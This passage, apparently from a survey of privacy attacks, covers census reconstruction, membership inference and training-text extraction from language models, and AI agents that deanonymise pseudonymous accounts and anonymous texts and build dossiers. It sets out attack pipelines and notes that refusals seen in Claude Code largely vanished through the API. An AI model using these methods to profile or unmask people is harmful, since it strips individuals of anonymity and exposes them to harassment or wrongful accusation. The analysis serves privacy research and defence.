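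Critics also argued that an intruder could not tell the correct records from the wrong ones. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) claimed that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible. That objection fails for the 97 million people whose grouped-age records, according to the Bureau's solver, have only one solution. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works even without a unique solution. The program starts from a random set of records and adjusts it until its totals come close to the published ones. It repeats this many times and ranks each record by how often it appears. Records that appear more often are more likely to be real, so an intruder can act on the top of the list and ignore the rest. The program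 ran on an ordinary desktop computer, using synthetic census records that the Bureau had released. When it started from a guess based on the population of each block, it recovered more records than the guess alone.

The harm this could do is less clear. Ruggles and Van Riper say that age, sex and race are not very sensitive, and that intruders can often find them in voter registrations. Abowd and colleagues reply that reconstruction could also reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child, or a household with more people than its lease allows. They have not demonstrated this, and Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt it would work, because the Bureau did not break down family relationships by age, sex and race for each block. Without those tables, many different households would usually fit the figures.

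Muralidhar and Ruggles also show that simple arithmetic is enough to reconstruct sex, age group, race and ethnicity for over 90% of the population. They make this point to rebut the Bureau's claim that new technology had made the attack possible, but if they are right, limited computing power never protected these records. Attaching names was harder because it required an outside list. In the group of 3.4 million, the commercial list exposed 560,000 people and the accurate list 2.3 million, both with a precision of about 95%. An adversary with better auxiliary information could therefore expose about four times as many people from the same tables. For 2020 the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which reduced that precision to 22% in a test on the 2010 data, while swapping half of all households left it at 78%.

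### Whether someone was in the data

Sometimes an adversary can learn something private just by knowing that a person's record was in a dataset. Knowing that someone was in a dataset of HIV patients, for instance, reveals a diagnosis. Determining whether a record was included is called membership inference. In 2008, Homer and colleagues published a membership inference attack on averages of genomic data. Their paper is listed in OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a course on data privacy.

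A simplified version shows why averages over many people can give one of them away. Suppose a study publishes, for each of m genetic variants, the share of its n participants who carry it. The adversary has the target's genome and knows how common each variant is in the general population. If the target took part, each published share moves very slightly towards the target's own genome, by about 1/n. One such shift is too small to notice, but the adversary can add them up:

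T = Σ (xⱼ − pⱼ)(fⱼ − pⱼ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if the target carries variant j and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is the share of the population that carries it, and fⱼ is the share in the study. T averages zero for someone outside the study and, if the variants are independent, about √(m/n) standard deviations above zero for a participant. With 1,000 participants and 100 variants, that is 0.3 standard deviations, too little to tell whether the target took part. With 100,000 variants it is ten, which leaves almost no doubt. Because many small signals add up, membership inference can succeed even when the noise is well above √n and reconstruction fails.

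A trained model is also a kind of summary of its data, and it tends to predict the examples it was trained on slightly better than others. But any model finds a nursery rhyme easy to predict, so a good prediction alone proves little. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, corrects for this. The adversary trains many reference models, some with the target example and some without, and records how well each predicts it. It then measures the score s that the real model gets on the same example, and calculates

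Λ = P(s | example in the training data) / P(s | example not in it)

A large Λ suggests that the example was in the training data. If the adversary knows both probabilities exactly, no other test based on the same score separates members from non-members better. An adversary with full access to the model might still find a more revealing score.

Training many reference models takes a lot of compute, so most research on language models had used weaker attacks, with results close to arbitrary. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA against models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly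 chosen non-member, and random guessing gives 0.5. Since the study did train the reference models, the attack was probably limited by how little a single text affects a model. The models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones, which may retain more.

An attack can have a good AUC but poor precision if few of the texts examined were in the training data, as in the earlier example of matching 1,000 accounts. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision drops from nearly perfect to much lower when few of the texts are from the training data and the developers have used standard methods to stop the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Those methods did not make the models less accurate.

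### Getting training text back out

A model reveals more when it reproduces its training text. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a document and checking whether it continues with the next 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Early attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). That paper also cites evidence that models reproduce more training text when they are larger or when the text was repeated more often in training.

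Some commercial models have memorised entire books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests of four commercial models on fourteen books. The researchers extracted *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. In most cases, however, they extracted part of the first chapter before the output diverged from the book. These results are weak evidence of how much private writing an adversary could extract, because copies and quotations of famous novels are all over the internet, while a nurse's forum comment may appear only once.

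Models usually choose each token partly at random, so an adversary can keep trying. If a model produces a memorised passage one time in 100, then 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing it at least once. But the adversary still has to recognise it among hundreds of other outputs. Repetition is therefore most useful to someone who can check the results, for example by testing whether a password works.

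Extraction claims also need to be compared with what a model could produce without having been trained on the text, just as the census attack needed to be compared with guessing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that in some tests, capable models reproduced passages from outside their training data about as often as passages from within it, because they were copying text already in the prompt. The paper recommends testing every model on comparable text that it was not trained on. Some published extraction rates may therefore be too high, but copying from the prompt is unlikely to explain how a model produced two whole novels from an opening passage.

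## Can a pseudonymous account be traced from what its owner says?

A pseudonym hides a person's name, but each post under it can add a fact that also appears somewhere next to that name. Over the years, a nurse on Reddit may have mentioned her city, her speciality, her twins and her marathon times. Many people fit each fact, but perhaps only she fits them all, and her hospital's website and her running club's results may show several of them with her name. Until recently she could still expect to stay anonymous, because nobody had a reason to spend a day reading her comments and searching for a match.

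The attack on the Netflix ratings didn't change this, because it needed data already arranged in a table. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* adds that such attacks took specialist knowledge and software written for each task. Lermen and colleagues say that identifying people from ordinary prose took skilled investigators, who reserved the work for high-value targets. For example, US agents identified the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, partly through an old forum post that contained his email address.

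Courts have treated the difficulty of piecing together public information as a form of privacy. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, give the example of a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove it from search results, because a search engine that gathers scattered facts can interfere with privacy even if every source is public. In US law, the same idea is called practical obscurity. US courts have also held that long-term tracking of someone's movements is a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if anyone could have observed each movement.

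### How a program matches two accounts

Besides the web-searching program described earlier, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline that compares two fixed collections of profiles. This let them test thousands of accounts and vary the difficulty. They call the pipeline's four stages extract, search, reason and calibrate.

First, a language model reads an account's posts and summarises whatever might distinguish the owner, such as a town, a profession or an unusual hobby. To search for a match, a program then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can quickly compare millions of these lists to produce a shortlist of similar profiles. The right person is often on the shortlist, but not reliably in first place.

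A language model then compares the shortlisted profiles with the target and picks the most likely one, or none. It can link "works nights on a children's ward" to "paediatric nurse", which may describe the same job. The program then rates how plausible each proposed match is, and the attacker acts only on matches rated above a chosen threshold.

The researchers compared this pipeline with versions of the Netflix algorithm adapted to each task. The table shows the share of people each method found when 99% of its guesses had to be right.

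| Task | Targets | Candidates | Pipeline | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier comments to their later ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Match film comments in one Reddit forum to those in five others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

In the first task, searching by embeddings alone found only 4.4% of people, so most of the improvement came from a model reading the shortlist. The comparison with the older method is a little unfair, because that method used a fixed list of 332 attributes while the pipeline could use anything in the text. In the film task, where both methods used the same titles, estimated ratings and dates, the pipeline still did better but found few people.

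### How much a person has said

In the film task, people who disclosed more were identified more often. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places, and at 90% precision the pipeline found 3.1% of them. It found 8.4% of users with two to four films in common, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The last group had only 241 people, and people who discuss many films may also say more distinctive things about each one. But the earlier calculation for Netflix records would predict this pattern.

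Bao and Carpuat found an even steeper rise in an experiment cited in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026). A program listed the eight most likely authors for some Reddit comments. The right author was on the list 2% of the time when the program had one comment, and 93% when it had 16. According to the paper, nearly all tools for disguising a writer treat each text separately, while a real adversary reads the whole account.

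Deleting old posts may not reduce the information available to an adversary. According to *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), traces elsewhere can identify people long after they have edited or removed the original posts. Many people also use the same nickname or profile picture on several sites, so an adversary can combine what they disclosed on each.

### More candidates, and targets who aren't there

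As with records without names, tracing an account gets harder as the pool of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to these and other measurements:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 · log₁₀ N

where N is the number of candidates. Every tenfold increase in the pool therefore costs about nine percentage points. Extended to 100 million candidates, the line gives a recall of 27%, while searching by embeddings alone would find nobody. This figure is very uncertain, because 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest pool they tested. Their Reddit experiment gives a lower estimate than the LinkedIn one for a pool of a million, at about 35% against 45%.

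All these figures assume that the target is somewhere in the pool. Suppose the nurse's hospital wants to know which accounts on a large forum belong to its staff. Nearly all of them belong to someone else, and each gives the program another opportunity to name an innocent employee. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. Among those accounts, R (recall) is the share for which the attack names the right person, and W is the share for which it names the wrong one. F is the share of all other accounts for which it names anyone. Suppose R = 50%, W = 5% and F = 1%. If every owner is on the hospital's list, 91% of the attack's guesses are right. If only one owner in 100 is on the list, this precision falls to 32%, and if only one in 10,000 is, it falls to 0.5%.

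The attacker can respond by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their pipeline could find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even when only one account in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, the attack could reach that precision only if it named someone for at most about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such accounts, so they can't have seen any false matches at that threshold. Seeing none in 5,000 is consistent with a false-match rate of up to about six in 10,000, and at that rate only 1.5% of the guesses would be right. The experiment was therefore too small to show that the attack would work when matches are this rare.

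### Would careful users be harder to trace?

To score an attack, researchers have to know who owns each account, so they mostly study people who weren't hiding. The Hacker News users in these experiments had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on their user pages. Lermen and colleagues removed names, links and usernames, but left employers, universities, places and interests. A person hiding from an employer would probably have mentioned fewer of these. The Reddit experiments have a different bias, because they split each account in two. Someone who opens a second account to keep something secret may discuss different things there.

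The researchers accept that their recall figure may be too high for these reasons, and smaller tests with the web-searching program suggest how much recall can vary. The program identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users. Among 25 academics on Reddit, it identified 13 and made five wrong guesses. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice there, it identified only 9 and made one wrong guess. Many of those 36 had discussed software engineering in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

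Lermen and colleagues reply that the rate of false matches should carry over to ordinary users even if recall doesn't, because they see no reason why a well-calibrated attacker would guess wrongly more often about an average profile. They conclude that a guess is likely to be right in any setting. The claim about false matches is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because precision falls if the attack makes fewer right guesses and just as many wrong ones. On Hacker News, the attack made 226 right guesses and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 90%. With the same number of more careful users, 23 right guesses and 25 wrong ones would have given a precision of 48%.

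One experiment involved people who expected to be anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and Li had already linked six of them to published work. Lermen and colleagues ran their program on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and for the other 22 it either refused the task or made no guess. The researchers checked the matches by hand and judged nine of the 11 correct, a precision of 82%, though they could not be certain. Scientists may be easier to trace than most people because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names.

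A far larger test on anonymised records re-identified very few people. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), testers attacked search data prepared for release under the EU's Digital Markets Act. They targeted 98,501 people, using a largely automated process for most of them, and re-identified 0.094%, or about 93. Counting every unclear result as correct would raise this to 0.867%, or about 850. The test shows that an automated attack can fail against almost everyone, but because it used search records, it doesn't show how safe talkative Reddit users are.

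Rewriting the text may help less. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested several tools that rewrite people's messages to AI systems before sending them, and found that the tools made a negligible difference to whether an adversary could identify the writer. *AgentDoxx* notes that earlier tests of such tools used only adversaries without web search, which may have made the tools look more effective than they were.

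### Cheaper, or also more capable?

Lermen and colleagues think cost has changed more than capability. In a follow-up, Paleka and colleagues tested this by building an agent that starts with a person's name and compiles a dossier from sources anyone can query. Three professional investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the investigators scored 55% on average after about four hours' work, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16.

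With more time, the agent reached 78% at an average cost of $70. This is some evidence that capability has improved too, but the investigators might also have scored higher with more time, and the test excluded the interviews and visits they can normally make. In the earlier study, letting the model reason for longer raised recall in the film task from 5.2% to 8.5%. This is also evidence that the models didn't simply remember the accounts from their training data, although Desai and colleagues found that a model can recognise some writers that way.

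The agent also made inferences that surprised the volunteers. It worked out one volunteer's home address, which he thought was not recorded anywhere on the internet, from his family's email domain, which contained the street's initials and the house number. It found another volunteer's long-standing anonymous social media account, and revealed a third's infidelity by comparing the dates of two relationships. A human could have made each of these connections, but would have needed to try many that led nowhere. The volunteers who reviewed their dossiers gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a human to do the equivalent work. 爱范儿 puts the cost of that human work at about $2,200, compared with $100 for the agent.

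One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details online, including an invented girlfriend and a wrong birth year. The agent concluded that he was deliberately obscuring his profile. The girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, and checking her used 5% of the agent's budget.

The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, but 97% found at least one error. In one case, a family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent mistook it for the volunteer's sister. In another, the agent wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements. Unlike the volunteers, an employer or a stalker usually wouldn't know enough to spot such mistakes, so a person may suffer for an account that belongs to someone else.

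Similar tools are already moving beyond research. Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, reports that the facial recognition company Clearview is testing one that matches a face, then searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, describes tools that combine leaked data with accounts, addresses and locations, which could let people with no investigative skill carry out mass harassment.

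## Can a single unsigned text be traced to its writer?

A program that matches whole accounts can draw on years of posts, but the writer of an anonymous letter, leaked memo or peer review may leave only one text, with no username or history. Authorship attribution is the task of identifying the writer from the text itself. Older methods need a list of suspects and samples of their writing. The newest language models can sometimes do without either.

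### Counting common words

The older methods belong to stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. They focus on function words such as "the", "but" and "upon", because people use these whatever the subject and rarely think about them. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace applied this idea to the *Federalist Papers*, essays supporting the proposed US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had both claimed the same twelve essays. In his other writing, Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison hardly ever used it. From the rates of "upon" and similar words, Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

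A common measure called Burrows' Delta combines many words. For each word, an analyst calculates how far its frequency in a text is above or below the average for all the texts, in standard deviations. This is the word's z-score. The distance between texts A and B is the average difference between their z-scores over m words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/m) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here is an invented example with three words:

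| | "the" | "but" | "which" | Distance from the unsigned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned text | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | |
| Anna's writing | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.9 | 0.33 |
| Ben's writing | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 | 1.27 |

Anna is the closer match. Real analysts use far more features. Desai and colleagues counted 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and layout when they used Delta to compare the prose of AI models. Other methods count short sequences of characters, such as "ise" or a comma followed by "but". Even a short text contains many of these sequences, which capture spelling, word endings and punctuation together.

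Delta always produces a closest candidate, even if the real writer isn't on the list. Long lists are also a problem because many people have similar writing habits. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues tested stylometry on 100,000 blogs, while most earlier studies had used no more than a few hundred authors. Given a few unsigned posts, their program picked the right blog more than 20% of the time. When it could leave cases unanswered, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only half as many authors.

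A language model that uses stylometry still needs a good list of possible authors. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for people who might have written a news article. It measures features such as sentence length and vocabulary, then uses GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to estimate how likely two articles are to share an author. When the agent proposed 20 candidates, the real author was among them 1.2% of the time. With a database of authors and articles collected in advance, this rose to 78.1%.

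The measurements did help with matching. In one test, half of the articles were by a single target, and the agent had ten samples of the target's work. The measurements raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50, about what tossing a coin would score, to about 0.65.

### One text and no suspects

Desai and colleagues gave the models one text per prompt, without the list, and asked for the writer's name, the evidence and a confidence level. The models had no web access, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training. To make sure the models weren't simply remembering them, the researchers collected 18,677 texts that had either never been public or appeared online after 22 September 2026. The training data of the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, ends in June 2026.

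| Texts | Number | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for the ICML 2020 conference | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Other private reviews, by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
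| Reviews published by open-review journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

ICML is a machine-learning conference whose reviewers are anonymous. Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote the study, had co-chaired the conference's programme in 2020 and ran this test himself, with an ethics board's approval. The reviews came from 3,342 people, so a random guess would almost never be right. For a sample of 2,000 reviews, the researchers also gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so it could have scored at most 84%.

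The figure for open-review journals is low because it includes 770 reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, against 39% of the rest. It was right for 78% of reviews from Nature Portfolio journals, whose reviewers are often prominent.

The study's often-quoted figure of 69% for Reddit covers only comments by the most active users. The researchers measured activity by counting each user's posts and comments in the same subreddit (a forum on one subject) over the year to May 2026.

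| Posts and comments in that subreddit | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

Even the 31% for all comments overstates the risk to a typical user, because the most active people wrote a disproportionate share of them. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the users at least once. The researchers had also picked subreddits where people write at length, and results ranged from 79% in a forum on the programming language C++ to 13% in one on anthropology. Most of these users were also writing where they usually write, which might not be true of a nurse who opens a second account to complain about her hospital.

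### Familiarity, effort and confidence

Activity matters because a model can recognise people only if it has learned their writing or facts about them. The researchers gave each model a name or username and asked it to rate its knowledge of the person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting activity. One model's ratings also predicted another's success, so the ratings probably reflect how much someone has published. People can therefore roughly estimate their exposure by asking a model for this rating, and an attacker can choose targets the same way.

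Longer reasoning, as mentioned earlier, raised the identification rate from 8% to 38% for Reddit users a little familiar to Fable 5.2, but this result rests on only 19 accounts. About two-thirds of the gain came from raising effort from high to maximum. At maximum effort the model also identified 8% of comments from unfamiliar accounts, compared with none at lower settings. The main Reddit results used high effort, so an attacker willing to pay for more would probably do better.

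An attacker also needs to know which answers to trust. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who ignored the rest would keep about four-fifths of the right answers and discard about 95% of the wrong ones. Not every model's stated confidence is this useful. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was 43% confident on average but right 5% of the time.

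Another check is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Fable 5.2 gave the same name in all five runs for 404 Reddit comments, and that name was correct for 310 of them (77%). Both checks would be less reliable on texts written almost entirely by people the model has no information about.

### Style or subject?

A model might name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers. When they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, it named a co-author of 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. Knowing the subject therefore accounts for much of the accuracy on papers. The full text also contains arguments, methods and citations, so the rest isn't purely style.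 Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 72% of papers that cited their authors' own work, and of 42% of those that didn't.

A peer review's subject alone does almost nothing to identify its writer. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review itself. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who gave away their identity by citing their own work, but those reviewers wrote only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews.

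A review also contains opinions, which may be as distinctive as its wording. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of each new paper and a list of five experts in the field to choose from. The models narrowed down the author more efficiently than people did, even when clues from style and citations were excluded. Gloire and Mitra attribute this to stable habits in how researchers frame problems and choose what to study. However, picking one of five experts is much easier than naming an author without a list.

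A model can combine all these clues. When Fable 5.2 correctly named a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability*, it listed three pieces of evidence: the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how income relates to happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Many people fit each one, just as many share a postcode or a birth date, but few fit all three. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so lists like this are only weak evidence about the role of style.

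Some writers have tested whether their style carries over to new subjects. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts, something she wrote in high school, and genres in which she had never published. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) adds that 150-word snippets were enough. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle as saying that Claude needed 1,132 words of a chapter from an unpublished science fiction novel. It needed fewer for a eulogy she gave for her mother.

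These are single cases, and people who test a model on their own writing can be misled. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text the account holder had written. The researchers then used the API, the direct connection that developers use, for nearly all their tests.

### Disguising a text

The easiest defence is to have a model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to make the style less identifiable while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 to name the writers.

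| Texts | Named before rewriting | Named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% |
| Public reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting prevented most attributions of private reviews, so wording must matter a great deal there. It gave little protection to papers, whose content is often enough to identify the writer, or to well-known authors. Of 34 stories by people very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers didn't test the rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, which did better than Opus 5.5 on every kind of original text, so the table probably understates what the strongest model could recover.

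Letting a model write the whole text may hide the writer better, judging by the 3.5% accuracy on reviews labelled as AI-written. But people who do this may also be less well known, which could partly explain the low accuracy. The text may also contain less of what they wanted to say. Zhang and Zhang propose a middle option, in which an agent lists the features that gave the writer away and turns them into instructions for rewriting. They report that this makes authors harder to identify, but instructions based on one agent's list may miss clues that another model would use.

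People can also disguise their own style. In 2012 Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked volunteers with no training in stylometry to hide their style. The methods of the time did no better than random guessing at identifying them. When the volunteers imitated another writer, they fooled some methods up to 67% of the time. Those methods looked only at style, so the experiment doesn't show how well a manual disguise would work against a model that also uses content.

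In summer 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tested his own anonymity in response to claims that AI text analysis would end anonymity online. He announced that he had written a published document of medium importance to Ethereum at some point this decade, and challenged people to find it. This reversed the usual problem, because searchers knew the author and had to find the text. It was also a severe test of anonymity, because Buterin has published so much on the same subject that searchers could use for comparison. Finding his document would therefore not show that searchers could trace a text by someone who has published less.

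Models can now imitate a specific person's writing. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the subreddit. Of the 166 accounts that the model both knew and could identify from real comments, there were 74 to which it later attributed at least one of its own imitations. A writer who used such imitations as a disguise would shift suspicion onto someone else. Because this kind of imitation is possible, even a confident attribution doesn't prove who wrote a text.

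Developers could train models to refuse these requests. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API, so an attacker would use the API. Deleting old posts doesn't affect models that have already learned from them. It can help against models trained later, but only if no copies survive elsewhere.

### Writers who leave little to match

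Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that ordinary people have little to fear. Opus 5.5's results support this, since it could not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by people it had no information about. Fable 5.2 did slightly better, naming the writer for 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Semafor reports that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

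But a writer doesn't have to be famous to be recognised. Most of the active Reddit users were known only by a username. In *claude knows who you are*, Stevens describes himself as "one of the most minor Internet personalities", yet Claude identified him from several texts. Some were posts from his blog, which the model might have seen in training, but one was a set of private instructions he had written for Claude.

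Short texts are harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though there were only about 30 stories in each group, and the longer ones may have had better-known writers. A one-line comment may not contain enough information to distinguish its writer from thousands of others, however well an adversary reasons about it.

An adversary could still use a program that searches the web, like the one Lermen and colleagues built, to look for writing that the model doesn't remember. Newer models also recognise more people. The share of Reddit comments they could attribute rose from 17% with Opus 5.5 to 31% with Fable 5.2, and the two models came out less than two months apart. An unsigned text that is safe today may stay online for years, and if its writer publishes more under their own name, a later model will have more to match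 it with.

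## What can be inferred about people who disclosed nothing?

An adversary can learn about someone even if they never post anything and appear in no dataset. There is no account to trace or record to reconstruct, but the adversary can use patterns that hold for people in general, or what friends and relatives disclose.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a health insurer that does not know smoking is linked to lung disease. When a clinical study reports the link, the insurer raises the premium of Alice, a known smoker. It would have done so whether or not Alice took part. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 smokers in the study fell ill, or 15%. Without Alice's record, the figure would have been 14.99% or 15.00%, depending on whether she was among them. The insurer learned about her from the link and the fact that she smokes, and almost nothing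 from her own medical record.

Many privacy researchers don't count this as a breach. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) responds to a study that used census statistics to predict the race of 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and locations. It argues that such a prediction describes a relationship between names, places and race, that the prediction changes if the person moves, and that if it violated privacy, so would most medical research. Han and Wang's *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* argues instead that an accurate inference from other people's records can disclose private information. Asking whose data the adversary used helps to settle what a statistical office is responsible for, but Alice pays the higher premium either way, and a more capable adversary will find more patterns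 that apply to her.

### Why no useful release can teach nothing about anyone

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the much stricter aim that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. The smoking study fails this test. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that, in any reasonable setting, any useful release fails it for some adversary.

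Their example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose her height is secret, and an adversary hears that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This is of little use until the adversary learns the average. A statistical office then publishes women's average heights by nationality, and the Lithuanian figure is, say, 66 inches. The adversary now knows that Gross is 64 inches tall, even if she was never in the database. If the published figure were off by a tenth of an inch, the adversary's answer would be off by only a tenth of an inch too.

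The general proof works similarly. A useful release must contain something readers couldn't have guessed, such as the answers to four yes-or-no questions about a population. Suppose the answers are 1011 and the secret about one person is 0110. Someone who knows both compares them digit by digit, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, and gives the adversary the result, 1101. If all sixteen possible sets of answers are equally likely, the adversary learns nothing about the secret from 1101 alone. Once the office publishes 1011, the adversary can compare it with 1101 in the same way and recover 0110.

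Dwork and Naor show how to do the same when the answers are only partly unpredictable, or when the office publishes them with some errors. The attack takes little computation, so even an adversary with limited computing power could carry it out. They concede that the adversary is "arguably contrived", because somebody has to craft the hint. But the data holder could meet Dalenius's aim only by publishing nothing useful. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the adversary is one of the intended readers of a public statistic.

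Kifer and Machanavajjhala reached a similar conclusion in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), but their adversary needs no hint, only knowledge of how people's data are connected. Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. An office publishes the number of cases at their address, with a random error of one or two to hide whether any one person is ill. If the published figure is 9, the true count must be 10, so Bob is ill. The error can't hide this because the other nine records contain the same information about him.

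Suppose a release lets readers tell two possible databases apart 99% of the time, and Bob is ill in one and healthy in the other. An adversary who knows that one of the two is real, but has no idea which, can tell with 99% confidence whether Bob is ill. Any privacy guarantee must therefore either assume something about what the adversary knows or be weaker than Dalenius wanted. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee, since it limits only what a person's own record adds to what an adversary can learn.

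### Facts that people leave out

These proofs concern the worst case. Researchers have studied what a realistic adversary could infer by testing language models on texts that leave facts unstated, a task called attribute inference. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complained online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", which OpenAI's GPT-4 identified as a manoeuvre drivers make in Melbourne. From the comments of 520 Reddit users, GPT-4 inferred 85.5% of their attributes correctly on its first guess. After a commercial anonymisation tool had masked places, ages, organisations and similar details, accuracy on location was still about 55%, down from about 86%, although the tool was meant to remove every mention of a place.

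*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents, which plan the search, collect comments, infer attributes and resolve contradictions. The table compares its results on synthetic comments with the earlier results on real profiles, but the columns are only roughly comparable because the texts differ.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit profiles | GPT-5 with four agents, synthetic comments |
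|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 96% |
| Place of birth | 93% | 95% |
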